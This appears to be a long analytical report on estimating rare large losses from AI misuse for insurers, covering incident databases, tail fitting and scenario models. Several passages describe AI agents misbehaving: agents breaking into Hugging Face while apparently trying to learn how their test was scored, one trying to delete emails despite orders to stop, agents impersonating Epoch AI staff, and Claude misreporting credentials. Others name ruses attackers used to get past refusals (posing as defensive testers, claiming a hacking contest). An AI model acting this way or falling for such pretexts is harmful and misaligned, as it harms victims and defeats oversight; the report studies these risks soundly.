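The figures in the second column come from Stanford University's yearly AI Index, as the consultancy RockCyber reports them. In the last column, the share of cases in which AI ran the attack rises from zero in 2024 to 45% in 2026. If AI-run attacks differ in severity from attacks in which a person only asked a chatbot for help, a curve fitted to the 2024 cases would describe a kind of attack that makes up a shrinking share of cases.

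AI companies publish case studies of misuse they detected on their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which follows three reports from 2025, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It gives examples but no totals. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic describes these cases as the most notable rather than as typical misuse, so they are a poor sample for estimating how severity is distributed. OpenAI gave a rough total in October 2025, saying it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024.

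Finally, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. Misuse mostly qualifies only if it causes what the law calls catastrophic harm, where a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. None of the hacking campaigns described below would clearly pass this severity threshold. The state will publish anonymised summaries from January 2027, so there is no public count yet.

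### Why a count can rise

The number of recorded incidents rises when misuse rises, but also when people look harder for it. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), a quarterly review by the AI Incident Database's editor, covers 101 new entries for August to October 2025. The review for May to July 2026 covers 148, and the database added another 210 by the middle of November. At least 47 of the 148 describe events from before 2026, which the editor found while working through older reports.

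At least 15 of the 148 also come from Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around its election, searched back through the local press, and found many cases that foreign media had ignored. He warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. A similar search in any other country would probably find more cases too, so the database must be missing many. The totals for past years also change as the editors add cases, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

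The OECD's monitor depends even more on the press, because news articles are its only source. Its entries have grown in number but fallen as a share of all AI news. It can also count one event several times, as in October 2026, when it listed the same wave of attacks on South Korean banks under three headings. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older entries, so a jump around that date could be as misleading as the one in the terrorism data when a new organisation took over that database.

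Company figures depend on what companies look for and what they choose to publish. In 2024 OpenAI removed a feature that let search engines find shared chats, and it logged the link removals as moderation actions. These removals made up more than 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year. Used as a measure of misuse, the raw count would misleadingly show a surge in 2024 and a collapse in 2025.

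Most cyberattack cases also have few independent sources. Of the 289 cases in *AI Hacking Incidents*, 201 have only one independent publisher and another 31 are known only through an incident database. If one or two security companies stopped publishing, the yearly count could drop even if attackers behaved the same way.

### Incidents per use

Because the number of users is growing so fast, the number of incidents can rise even as incidents per use fall. Trout and colleagues divided an index of incidents by an index of usage and estimated that incidents per use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025.

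The incident index is the average of four series, each set to 1 in 2023:

- cases in the AI Incident Database that involve generative AI;
- OpenAI's figures for complaints under EU law, its own moderation actions, and its reports of child sexual abuse material;
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reports of child sexual abuse material;
- lawsuits involving generative AI.

The usage index averages the number of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on AI models, with double weight on spending. By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 and the usage index was 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage was 19.6% of its 2023 value.

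Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio after removing each series in turn, and it ended between 11% and 31%. They then removed two series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions overall. The exception left out the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, leaving only the company figures, and its incident index for 2025 was 146 instead of 3.77. They attribute this to missing data for 2023, which is surely right. The missing data also mean that the two series closest to a measure of misuse cannot support a trend from 2023. The lawsuits include copyright disputes, which are not misuse as defined here.

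Only one comparison uses incident and usage data from the same company. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of the two fell by about 12%. The combined index, by contrast, fell by an average of 56% a year. Trout and colleagues think OpenAI was getting better at detecting violations, which would hide some of the fall in misuse per message. Alternatively, misuse per message may have barely fallen.

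The rate of misuse per user can fall without models becoming safer. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are attackers, and two years later 4,000 of 20 million are. The rate has fallen by 80%, but there are four times as many attackers, and each is as dangerous as before. Ordinary people and businesses probably account for most of the growth in usage, so some dilution of this kind is likely.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that their index covers only three years, mixes harms with attempts that companies blocked, and reflects press attention and spending on detection. They add that the ratio does not indicate the absolute level of risk or how losses are distributed. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI systems. The company gains if AI looks safe enough to insure, and also if it looks dangerous enough to need insurance, so its interest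 does not clearly favour either finding.

### Is the largest loss growing?

The same report argues that the worst cases are becoming more severe. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which cost the airline a few hundred dollars. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since filed a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies.

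These examples are weak evidence about misuse because nobody in them used AI to cause harm on purpose. They are also hand-picked, and the Air Canada case was probably not the costliest AI failure of 2022. If α is 2, a 3.77-fold rise in incidents would make the largest loss nearly four times as big, even with an unchanged tail. A proper test would compare the largest loss in each year under one definition, but nobody has published such a series.

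The evidence from Anthropic's Mythos models is stronger, although it concerns what attackers could do, not what they have done. Trout and colleagues report that the models, with their safeguards disabled or circumvented, exploited flaws that had survived decades of expert review, and that the US government barred or delayed some wider releases of such models, partly on national security grounds. If a criminal group had the same ability, the largest possible attack would be larger, because one flaw can expose many victims, as in the MOVEit theft. Defenders can use the models to find the same flaws first, so the risk depends largely on who gets access and how quickly companies install the fixes.

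### Extortion, espionage and swarms

Anthropic (2025) reported in August that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into networks, steal data and extort the owners. The campaign hit at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped choose which files to steal, studied the victims' finances to set the ransoms, and wrote the ransom notes. Instead of encrypting the data, the criminal threatened to publish it, as many ransomware gangs now do.

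Some demands exceeded $500,000. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, about a ninth of the largest known ransom. The report gives demands, not payments, so the actual loss could be far lower. The speed was new, since one person did work that would normally take a team.

Anthropic's November 2025 report described a more ambitious campaign, which the company attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made a handful of decisions. Claude also reported finding passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The harm was stolen information, which is hard to value in money. An analyst could also count the campaign as 30 attacks, a few successful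 break-ins, or a single event.

Attackers adapted to safeguards in both cases. The espionage group split its attack into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude that the group worked for a security company and was running defensive tests. Google published a clearer example in November 2025. Its Gemini model refused to help a China-linked group find weaknesses in a system the group had broken into. The group then claimed to be taking part in a hacking contest, got useful answers, and kept using that excuse.

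Much less is known about what attackers do after a company bans them. Anthropic banned the accounts in both of its cases, but a company can watch attackers only while they use its service. A banned group can open new accounts, switch to another company's model, or download a model and run it privately, where no company can record what it does. Such moves would make misuse appear to fall at the company with the strictest enforcement, even if the total stayed the same.

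By autumn 2026, AI agents were carrying out many attacks. *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Dupré, 2026) reports that one criminal used a swarm of agents to attack more than 100 companies. *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (Beinsure, 2026) appears to describe the same campaign, and reports that the agents attacked over 1,200 websites and that some successful break-ins cost about $50.

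If roughly one attempt in twelve succeeds and success costs so little, criminals can profit from victims who were once too small to bother with. Attacks would then become more frequent, and most of the additional ones would be small. An analyst who fitted a tail to the new data with a low threshold would get a higher α, and so a lighter tail, even though large companies were in no less danger than before.

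The attacks on South Korean banks that October exposed the data of tens of thousands of customers. The OECD's monitor labels them AI-driven, but one of its entries relies on an article that mentions only the possibility that the hackers used AI. Which 2026 campaign was the most serious depends on whether an analyst counts companies or people, and converting either count into money requires further assumptions.

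In November 2026, Google's threat analysts announced what they called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, which Russian-speaking hackers ran with a system called exploit_agent. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 25 attacks since 2023 that AI ran on its own, so whether this was the first depends on the definition of "fully automated". Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that such tools are fast but leave obvious traces. Investigators will catch these attacks more often than quiet ones, so published cases probably overstate how common they are.

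Anthropic's 2026 report also covers attempts to misuse Claude for biology and conventional weapons. These kinds of misuse could kill the most people, but the attempts may be recorded with no deaths because the company disrupted every operation it describes. A curve fitted to completed harm leaves out these attempts, just as a database of completed terrorist attacks omits plots that police foiled.

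### AI in terrorist plots

Attackers have consulted chatbots before several violent attacks. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article, lists a bomber who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 and a school shooter in Canada in February 2026. Police described the Las Vegas bombing, which killed only the bomber, as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. The AI Incident Database lists two more attacks from 2025, a shooting at Florida State University and a school stabbing in Finland that injured three pupils.

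CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* describes the most serious case linked to an organised group. In November 2025 a bombing in Delhi killed more than a dozen people, and Indian investigators say the main suspect, who had ties to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make explosives. The passage CSIS quotes from the charge sheet is about building a rocket, but the fatal bomb was in a car, so the passage doesn't establish that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

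Organised groups mostly use AI for propaganda, translation and recruitment. CSIS expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent. It does not expect a large rise in sophisticated attacks, because many plots fail through stress, inexperience or poor logistics. It notes that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and that groups prefer weapons they know will work.

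*Overlooking the obvious* treats ordinary weapons as the greater concern. It compares the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed 5 people by its count, with the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. It attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, and argues that AI can help with all three.

The two views imply different tails. If AI mainly helps incompetent attackers succeed, there will be more attacks of ordinary size and α may hardly change. If it turns attacks like Boston into attacks like Oklahoma City, severity grows faster with planning, which lowers α in Clauset and colleagues' model. We can't yet tell from the record which view is right. The Delhi bombing passes the ten-death threshold that Clauset and Woodard used, but one event is too few to fit a curve. None of these cases shows what the attacker would have managed without a chatbot, either.

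### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign that anyone had altered the public models. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills, though Hugging Face's description of an attack that AI drove "end-to-end" would have fitted a criminal campaign equally well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents had joined in and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

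No person intended the break-in, so it is not AI misuse. Adding it to the 177 cyberattacks that *AI Hacking Incidents* lists for 2026 would change the yearly count by less than 1%. If an analyst counted each agent as an attacker, the break-in would add more to the count than all the year's other cases combined.

The AI Incident Database does not separate deliberate misuse from unintended harm. Its group for AI agents and cybersecurity gained 11 entries between May and July 2026. Of the first nine, six describe people misusing AI, such as a trick that made a trading bot hand over $200,000 in tokens. The other three describe unintended harm, including an agent that tried to delete its user's emails despite orders to stop. In November the database logged a case in which a testing company's agents tried to hack the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff.

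Analysts should model misuse and misbehaviour separately because they have different causes. Misuse depends on how many people want to cause harm and what stops them, while misbehaviour depends on how companies train, test and contain their agents. A new law against hacking tools might reduce misuse and leave misbehaviour unchanged. A pooled count could also stay level while one class rose and the other fell. The total still matters to an insurer who pays for both, but the insurer can forecast each class separately and add the forecasts.

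The boundary between misuse and unintended harm will become harder to draw. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers becoming "babysitters" for agents that attack sites on their own. If a criminal tells an agent to steal from a shop and the agent also shuts down a hospital, the crime is misuse, even though nobody ordered the worst of the harm.

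### Does any record allow a tail fit?

Fitting a tail requires the size of each event on one scale, which most published records lack. Researchers at MIT have had a language model rate every case in the AI Incident Database for severity in 13 categories of harm. The OECD's monitor also uses a language model to assign severity, based on up to three news articles per event. Such ratings can show whether serious cases are becoming more common, but they group losses of different sizes together, and a change in press coverage can shift the ratings. The FBI publishes the total loss for complaints that mention AI, but not the individual losses.

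A few entries in the AI Incident Database give amounts. Seven cases from May to July 2026 with a sum of money in their titles range from about $2,000, lost to a cloned voice in India, to $75 million in proceeds for scam networks that used one AI platform. With the smallest sum as the threshold, the method of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman gives an α of about 1.2. That would mean an infinite average loss, and about one case in 22 would exceed $1 billion.

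The result is an artefact of how cases get into the database. Small frauds rarely make the news, so the seven losses average about $11 million, more than 250 times the average for the FBI's AI-related complaints. The amounts also measure different things, since the $75 million is the income of whole networks over time and the $2,000 is one victim's loss.

Recording many victims as one entry can by itself produce a heavy tail. The database includes a Taiwanese romance scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to take about $28 million from more than 20,000 people. This is among the largest AI-enabled frauds in the database when counted as one event, but counting by victim would turn it into about 20,000 losses averaging about $1,400 each.

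Insurers are better placed to solve this problem, because they know what each claim cost. Trout and colleagues want them to pool their claims in a database with a standard description of each incident. They also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents and to run a voluntary, anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. Insurers see only insured losses, and many policies now exclude AI, so a pooled record would still be incomplete. But it would list individual losses in one currency, and no public record of AI misuse now has enough of those to estimate α.

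## Estimating rare large harms from a short AI misuse record

Suppose a group of insurers pools its claims and finds 40 AI misuse incidents that each cost at least $100,000. The insurers want to know the chance that at least one of the next 100 such incidents will cost $100 million or more, which is 1,000 times the $100,000 threshold.

### Forty invented incidents

Suppose the 40 losses give an α of 2.4. Each incident then has a 1 in 15,800 chance (1,000^−1.4) of reaching $100 million, and the chance that at least one of the next 100 incidents is that large is 0.6%.

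The largest loss in such a record would typically be about $1.4 million, so the estimate concerns a loss about 70 times larger than any the insurers have seen. It is right only if the curve keeps its shape up to that size.

The estimate also depends on α, which 40 incidents leave very uncertain. The standard error is (α − 1)/√n, here 1.4/√40, or about 0.22. The true α could easily lie anywhere from 2.0 to 2.8, a little under two standard errors either way. The last column of the table gives the single loss with a 1 in 200 chance of occurring in a year with 100 incidents. Trout and colleagues explain that capital rules typically require insurers to be able to survive a 1-in-200-year loss.

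| Tail exponent α | Chance that one incident reaches $100 million | Chance of at least one in the next 100 | 1-in-200-year single loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | $2 billion |
| 2.2 | 1 in 4,000 | 2.5% | $380 million |
| 2.4 | 1 in 15,800 | 0.6% | $120 million |
| 2.6 | 1 in 63,000 | 0.16% | $49 million |
| 2.8 | 1 in 251,000 | 0.04% | $24 million |

Using only the best estimate of α gives a 0.6% chance of a disaster, which is too low because it ignores the uncertainty in α. If α is 2.0, the chance is about nine percentage points higher, but if α is 2.8, it is only about half a point lower. Averaging over all plausible values of α, weighted by how well each fits the 40 losses, gives about 1.7%.

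Even a range that allows for the uncertainty in α may be too narrow. In Cui, Rohe and Zhang's tests on artificial data, the least reliable ranges came from records that typically had fewer than 100 events above the threshold, not many more than this record has.

### A new method that the record misses

Now suppose that 5% of incidents use a new method with an α of 1.7, while the other 95% still follow the old curve. The chance that one incident reaches $100 million becomes

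0.95 × 1,000^−1.4 + 0.05 × 1,000^−0.7

or about 1 in 2,200. That is seven times the old figure, and the new method accounts for 87% of it. The chance of at least one such loss in the next 100 incidents rises from 0.6% to 4.5%.

A record of 40 incidents would contain two of the new kind on average, but 13% of the time (0.95^40) it would contain none. Even when present, they hardly stand out, because the median loss is $270,000 for the new method and $164,000 for the old one. If an analyst fits one curve to all 40 incidents, the estimate of α is typically about 2.33, well within one standard error of 2.4. That estimate implies a 1% chance of a disaster in the next 100 incidents, less than a quarter of the true figure.

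The gap widens if the new method works well and attackers move to it. When a fifth of them use it, the chance of a disaster in the next 100 incidents is 15%.

### No disaster so far

An analyst who distrusts the curve can rely only on the absence of disasters so far. If each incident has probability q of being a disaster, the chance of none in n incidents is (1 − q)^n. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher q would have produced at least one disaster more than 95% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on q is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

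For 40 incidents the bound is 7.5% per incident, which is almost useless because it allows a rate at which the next 100 incidents would almost certainly include a disaster. The fitted curve gives a chance per incident about 1,200 times lower, and nearly all of that difference comes from the assumption that the curve continues beyond the data. Without a curve, the insurers would need 30,000 incidents without a disaster to show that the chance per incident is below 1 in 10,000.

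A longer list gives a tighter bound if it is complete. The *AI Hacking Incidents* database lists 289 cyberattacks, which would give a bound of about 1% per attack if none of them was a disaster. The incidents must also be independent. If one gang's campaign produced 30 of the insurers' 40 incidents, the insurers have closer to 11 independent cases than 40, and the bound rises to about a quarter.

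By the same rule, an attack method that appears in none of the 40 incidents could still account for up to 7.5% of future ones. If its α were 1.7, the chance of a $100 million loss in the next 100 incidents would be about 6%, ten times the estimate from the fitted curve.

The rule of three assumes nothing about the shape of the tail, but it assumes that the next incident will come from the same process as the earlier ones. Before 2001, hijackers had seized several hundred airliners without crashing one into a building. The rule would have put the chance of such a crash below about 1% per hijacking. On September 11, hijackers seized four aircraft and meant to crash all of them. The bound correctly described the earlier hijackings, but the September 11 hijackers had a different purpose.

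After a structural break, such as attackers adopting a new tool, an analyst has no incidents from the new process and so cannot put an upper bound below 100% on the probability that an incident becomes a disaster. Ten incidents without a disaster would lower the 95% upper confidence bound to 26%, but by then attackers may have another new tool.

### Letting the model change

One remedy is to let the incident rate and the tail exponent α depend on time or on AI capability, for example α = a + b·c, where c is a model's score on a hacking test. This makes sense if better tools make the tail heavier, but it needs far more data. If α falls from 2.4 to 2.0 halfway through the record, with 20 incidents on each side of the change, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4, as large as the fall. A standard test would detect the fall less than 20% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it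 would require about 290 incidents in total.

The coefficient b is also hard to interpret. Between 2023 and 2026, AI models improved and gained users, and journalists and companies looked harder for misuse. A fitted b could reflect any of these changes. To forecast, the analyst must predict future test scores and assume the fitted line holds at scores no model has reached.

A mixture model instead fits each attack method separately and adds up the results, as Clauset and Woodard did for weapon types. But with only two incidents from the new method, the standard error of its α is 0.5. Analysts can borrow an α from an older crime, though the choice of crime largely determines the answer. Suppose again that the new method makes up 5% of incidents. With an α of 2.24, the estimate for large losses that victims reported to the French Gendarmerie, the chance of a disaster in the next 100 incidents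 is 0.7%. With an α of 1.46, one of the two estimates for the cost of recent hacks, the chance is 19%.

Analysts can watch for a change and refit when it comes, instead of modelling it. This works well for the rate of incidents. If insurers normally see ten incidents a quarter, an alarm set at 18 will go off by chance in about one quarter out of 70. If the rate doubles, the alarm has about a 70% chance of going off in the first quarter.

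Changes in the tail take much longer to detect. Even an analyst who knew the old tail exponent α exactly would need about 80 new incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.4 to 2.0. At ten incidents a quarter, that would take two years. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double six times in those two years.

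Severity ratings do not solve this problem, because so few incidents are severe. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tracked autonomous vehicle incidents with a score that gave more weight to serious ones. Raters judged 96% negligible or minor and only three "substantial". The weighted score rose while the number of incidents was stable, but the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

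Analysts can detect a break in the loss record sooner by watching for its causes than by waiting for losses to change. According to Trout and colleagues, Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to help ship 423 security fixes for the Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Analysts had reason to doubt older records of hacking losses that month, whatever losses were recorded. But AI companies release new models several times a year, and analysts who discard the old record each time will never have one long enough to use. They have to judge which releases matter.

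### Foiled attempts and attackers' incentives

Failed attempts can reveal ambitions that do not show up in actual losses. Suppose that during the period of the 40 incidents, police and AI companies stopped three attempts to cause at least $100 million of damage. If they catch three out of four such attempts, a fourth went unnoticed. If that attempt had a 2% chance of success, it contributed 0.02 expected disasters. The fitted curve implies 0.0025 expected disasters for the whole record, so the foiled attempts suggest a risk about eight times as high.

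That result depends on guesses about the share of attempts that defenders catch and the chance that an undetected attempt succeeds. If that chance is 0.1% instead of 2%, the estimate falls below the curve's. Still, only a record that includes foiled attempts would be likely to show an ambitious attack before one succeeds.

Game-theoretic models start from what attackers want. Suppose an attack costs $5,000 and succeeds one time in ten. It is then profitable only against victims who would yield more than $50,000. If AI cuts the cost to $500, that minimum falls to $5,000. This makes 25 times as many victims worth attacking if the amounts they could yield follow a power law with an α of 2.4. Defenders may respond by halving the success rate, which doubles the minimum and makes about 60% of those victims unprofitable to attack.

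Such a model can predict a change before any incident shows it and, unlike a fitted curve, includes the defenders' response. Here it predicts many more small incidents, since the richest victims were already worth attacking. But its predictions are only as accurate as the assumed costs and aims. A profit calculation does not apply to a saboteur, who may accept a loss to do damage.

### Building an estimate from scenarios

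A scenario model breaks an attack into parts and asks experts to estimate each one. The most detailed example for AI misuse is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from December 2025. It covers nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to state hackers engaged in espionage. Each has four risk factors:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

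The team first estimated each factor without AI, using past cases, industry reports and official statistics. They estimated the chance of success by dividing an attack into steps, such as gaining access and stealing passwords, and multiplying the probabilities of completing each step. Small improvements at each step therefore compound. If an attack has seven steps and AI raises the chance of completing each one from 70% to 80%, the overall chance of success rises from 8% to 21%.

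The team then linked the factors to two tests of AI hacking ability. Cybench contains 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws. Experts saw a task from one of the tests and estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve it. The team can use a new model's test results to predict the risk without waiting for incidents.

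Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited made these estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They worked alone, discussed their differences in a workshop and then estimated again. Each had to give 50 best guesses with ranges. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. A simulation then drew values from all the ranges thousands of times and combined them.

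With the best AI systems of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing. They rose further for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both tests. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. Losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. These falls are probably partly artefacts, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages.

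In the one scenario where the team could compare human experts with experts simulated by a language model, their probability estimates differed by no more than 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times as large. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

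For rare, very large harms, the model's main limitation is that it estimates an average yearly loss. The team acknowledges that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, that extreme events are hard to estimate by intuition, and that modelling the tail separately would be better. They also fitted each expert's damage estimate with a curve that has a fixed upper limit, which makes large losses hard to represent. The model leaves out defenders' responses, and the team says that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach.

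An analyst could combine the two approaches by asking experts how AI changes each factor and taking the tail from past losses. Suppose the invented record covers one year, and experts think AI will multiply the number of attackers by 1.5, attempts by 1.2, the chance of success by 1.5 and the damage by 1.5. The expected loss becomes about four times as large. The chance of a $100 million loss in a year rises nearly fivefold, from 0.25% to 1.2%, because greater damage per incident also pushes more incidents above $100 million. But if each of the four multipliers should have been 1.5 times higher, the estimated expected loss would be only about a fifth of the correct figure.

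### What insurers did after September 11

Insurers have had to price terrorism, a deliberate and adaptive threat, with hardly any record of large losses. Before the September 2001 attacks, many covered it in ordinary policies without charging properly for it. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which lost lives and property made up only about $56 billion. Insurers then began to exclude terrorism. Major construction projects stopped because banks required cover for loans, and airlines could not fly without insurance until the government intervened.

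Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the government bears part of the largest losses. Each year the Federal Insurance Office also asks insurers to estimate what a particular hypothetical attack would cost them. Insurers can do this without knowing how often such attacks occur, so attackers' adaptation does not undermine the estimate in the way it undermines a fitted frequency. But insurers still need a probability to set a price, and attackers may choose an attack that nobody thought to model.

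The programme has not removed the risk, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness because it works as a subsidy. They prefer the American arrangement for nuclear accidents, in which private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Because plant owners share the industry's portion, they have a reason to watch one another.

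Nuclear insurers had remarkably accurate ratings by the 1970s despite very little data, partly because they sent engineers to inspect the plants. Inspection could also help insurers price accidents involving AI agents, which they can test. It would probably help less with misuse, because attackers look for the faults that inspectors miss. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse.

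### Pricing an AI catastrophe

Insurers' position on AI resembles their position on terrorism before 2001. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that most of the policies RAND researchers reviewed neither cover nor exclude AI losses explicitly. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

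Insurers that explicitly cover AI mostly protect themselves with exclusions and payout limits in the tens of millions of dollars. A limit makes the average payout much less sensitive to α. In the invented record, the average loss per incident is $225,000 if α is 2.8, $350,000 if it is 2.4, and infinite if it is 2.0. With a limit of $10 million per incident, the average payouts are $222,000, $310,000 and $561,000, respectively. The insurer can therefore set a price despite the uncertainty about α, but the victim bears all losses above the limit, including nearly all the tail risk.

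A limit on each policy does not protect an insurer against correlated losses like those from the MOVEit theft. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that a flaw in a widely used AI model could cause such losses across many industries and countries, and that this risk is hard to model with existing methods (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*).

Insurers are therefore turning to scenarios. The Lloyd's Market Association asked 144 people, nearly all underwriters, how plausible and costly various AI losses would be. CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios* reports that they saw the greatest potential impact in insurance for professional mistakes. CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk* sets out a framework for AI events that could affect several kinds of insurance at once, though CyberCube profits from demand for its risk models.

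Trout and colleagues want each scenario to define the event and estimate the largest probable loss, as well as the losses to expect once in 100 or 250 years. Those last two estimates depend on how often such losses occur. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the US government extend its yearly terrorism exercise to the most severe AI risks. That would at least show which insurers could not survive a given event, without a forecast of how likely the event is.

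Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for AI catastrophes costing more than about $50 billion. They suggest a mutual insurer for these, owned by the leading AI companies, with government cover above it. They also suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds' price would reflect investors' estimate of the risk, but investors would know far less about it than the AI companies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* also recommends layered government cover modelled on the nuclear scheme, which Congress would prepare now and introduce in stages.

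Insurance can change attackers' behaviour. Some scholars cited by Trout and colleagues find that insurance against ransomware made the crime more profitable, because insured victims could afford to pay. An insurer's forecast may then become wrong partly because the insurer sold cover based on it.

### The case for simple extrapolation

Every alternative to the fitted curve requires more judgement. One expert in the hacking study gave a value for attackers with AI that was three times lower than the starting value without AI. To fit a curve, an analyst chooses a list of incidents, a threshold and a type of curve, and anyone with the same list can repeat the work. Scenario models also take their starting values from past frequencies, so attackers' adaptation can make those values wrong too.

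Experts' direct estimates of catastrophe are even harder to check. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who as a group gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. The individual estimates do not show which figure is closer to what the experts believe.

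Analysts can also soon check a fitted curve against new incidents, without waiting for a $100 million loss. With α at 2.4, about four of the next 100 incidents in the invented record should cost more than $1 million. If ten or more do, the curve is probably wrong, since that would happen less than 1% of the time if it were right.

Seismologists use a law in which each step up in magnitude makes earthquakes rarer by a constant factor. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) fitted this law to the mistakes that 21 language models made on easy questions, then used it to predict how many severe mistakes they would make on hard ones. The predicted ranking of the models was somewhat right, with a correlation of 0.44, but only four of the 21 predicted counts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true number. The other 17 were all too low.

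The slope of the curve was nearly the same for easy and hard questions, but hard questions produced more mistakes at every level of severity. An analyst would have seen the error from the number of minor mistakes on hard questions, without waiting for severe ones. If AI misuse changes in the same way, with more incidents of every size and the same α, a simple model that analysts refit often will do reasonably well. If attackers instead find a way to do far more damage in a few cases, neither the small incidents nor a refitted curve will give much warning.
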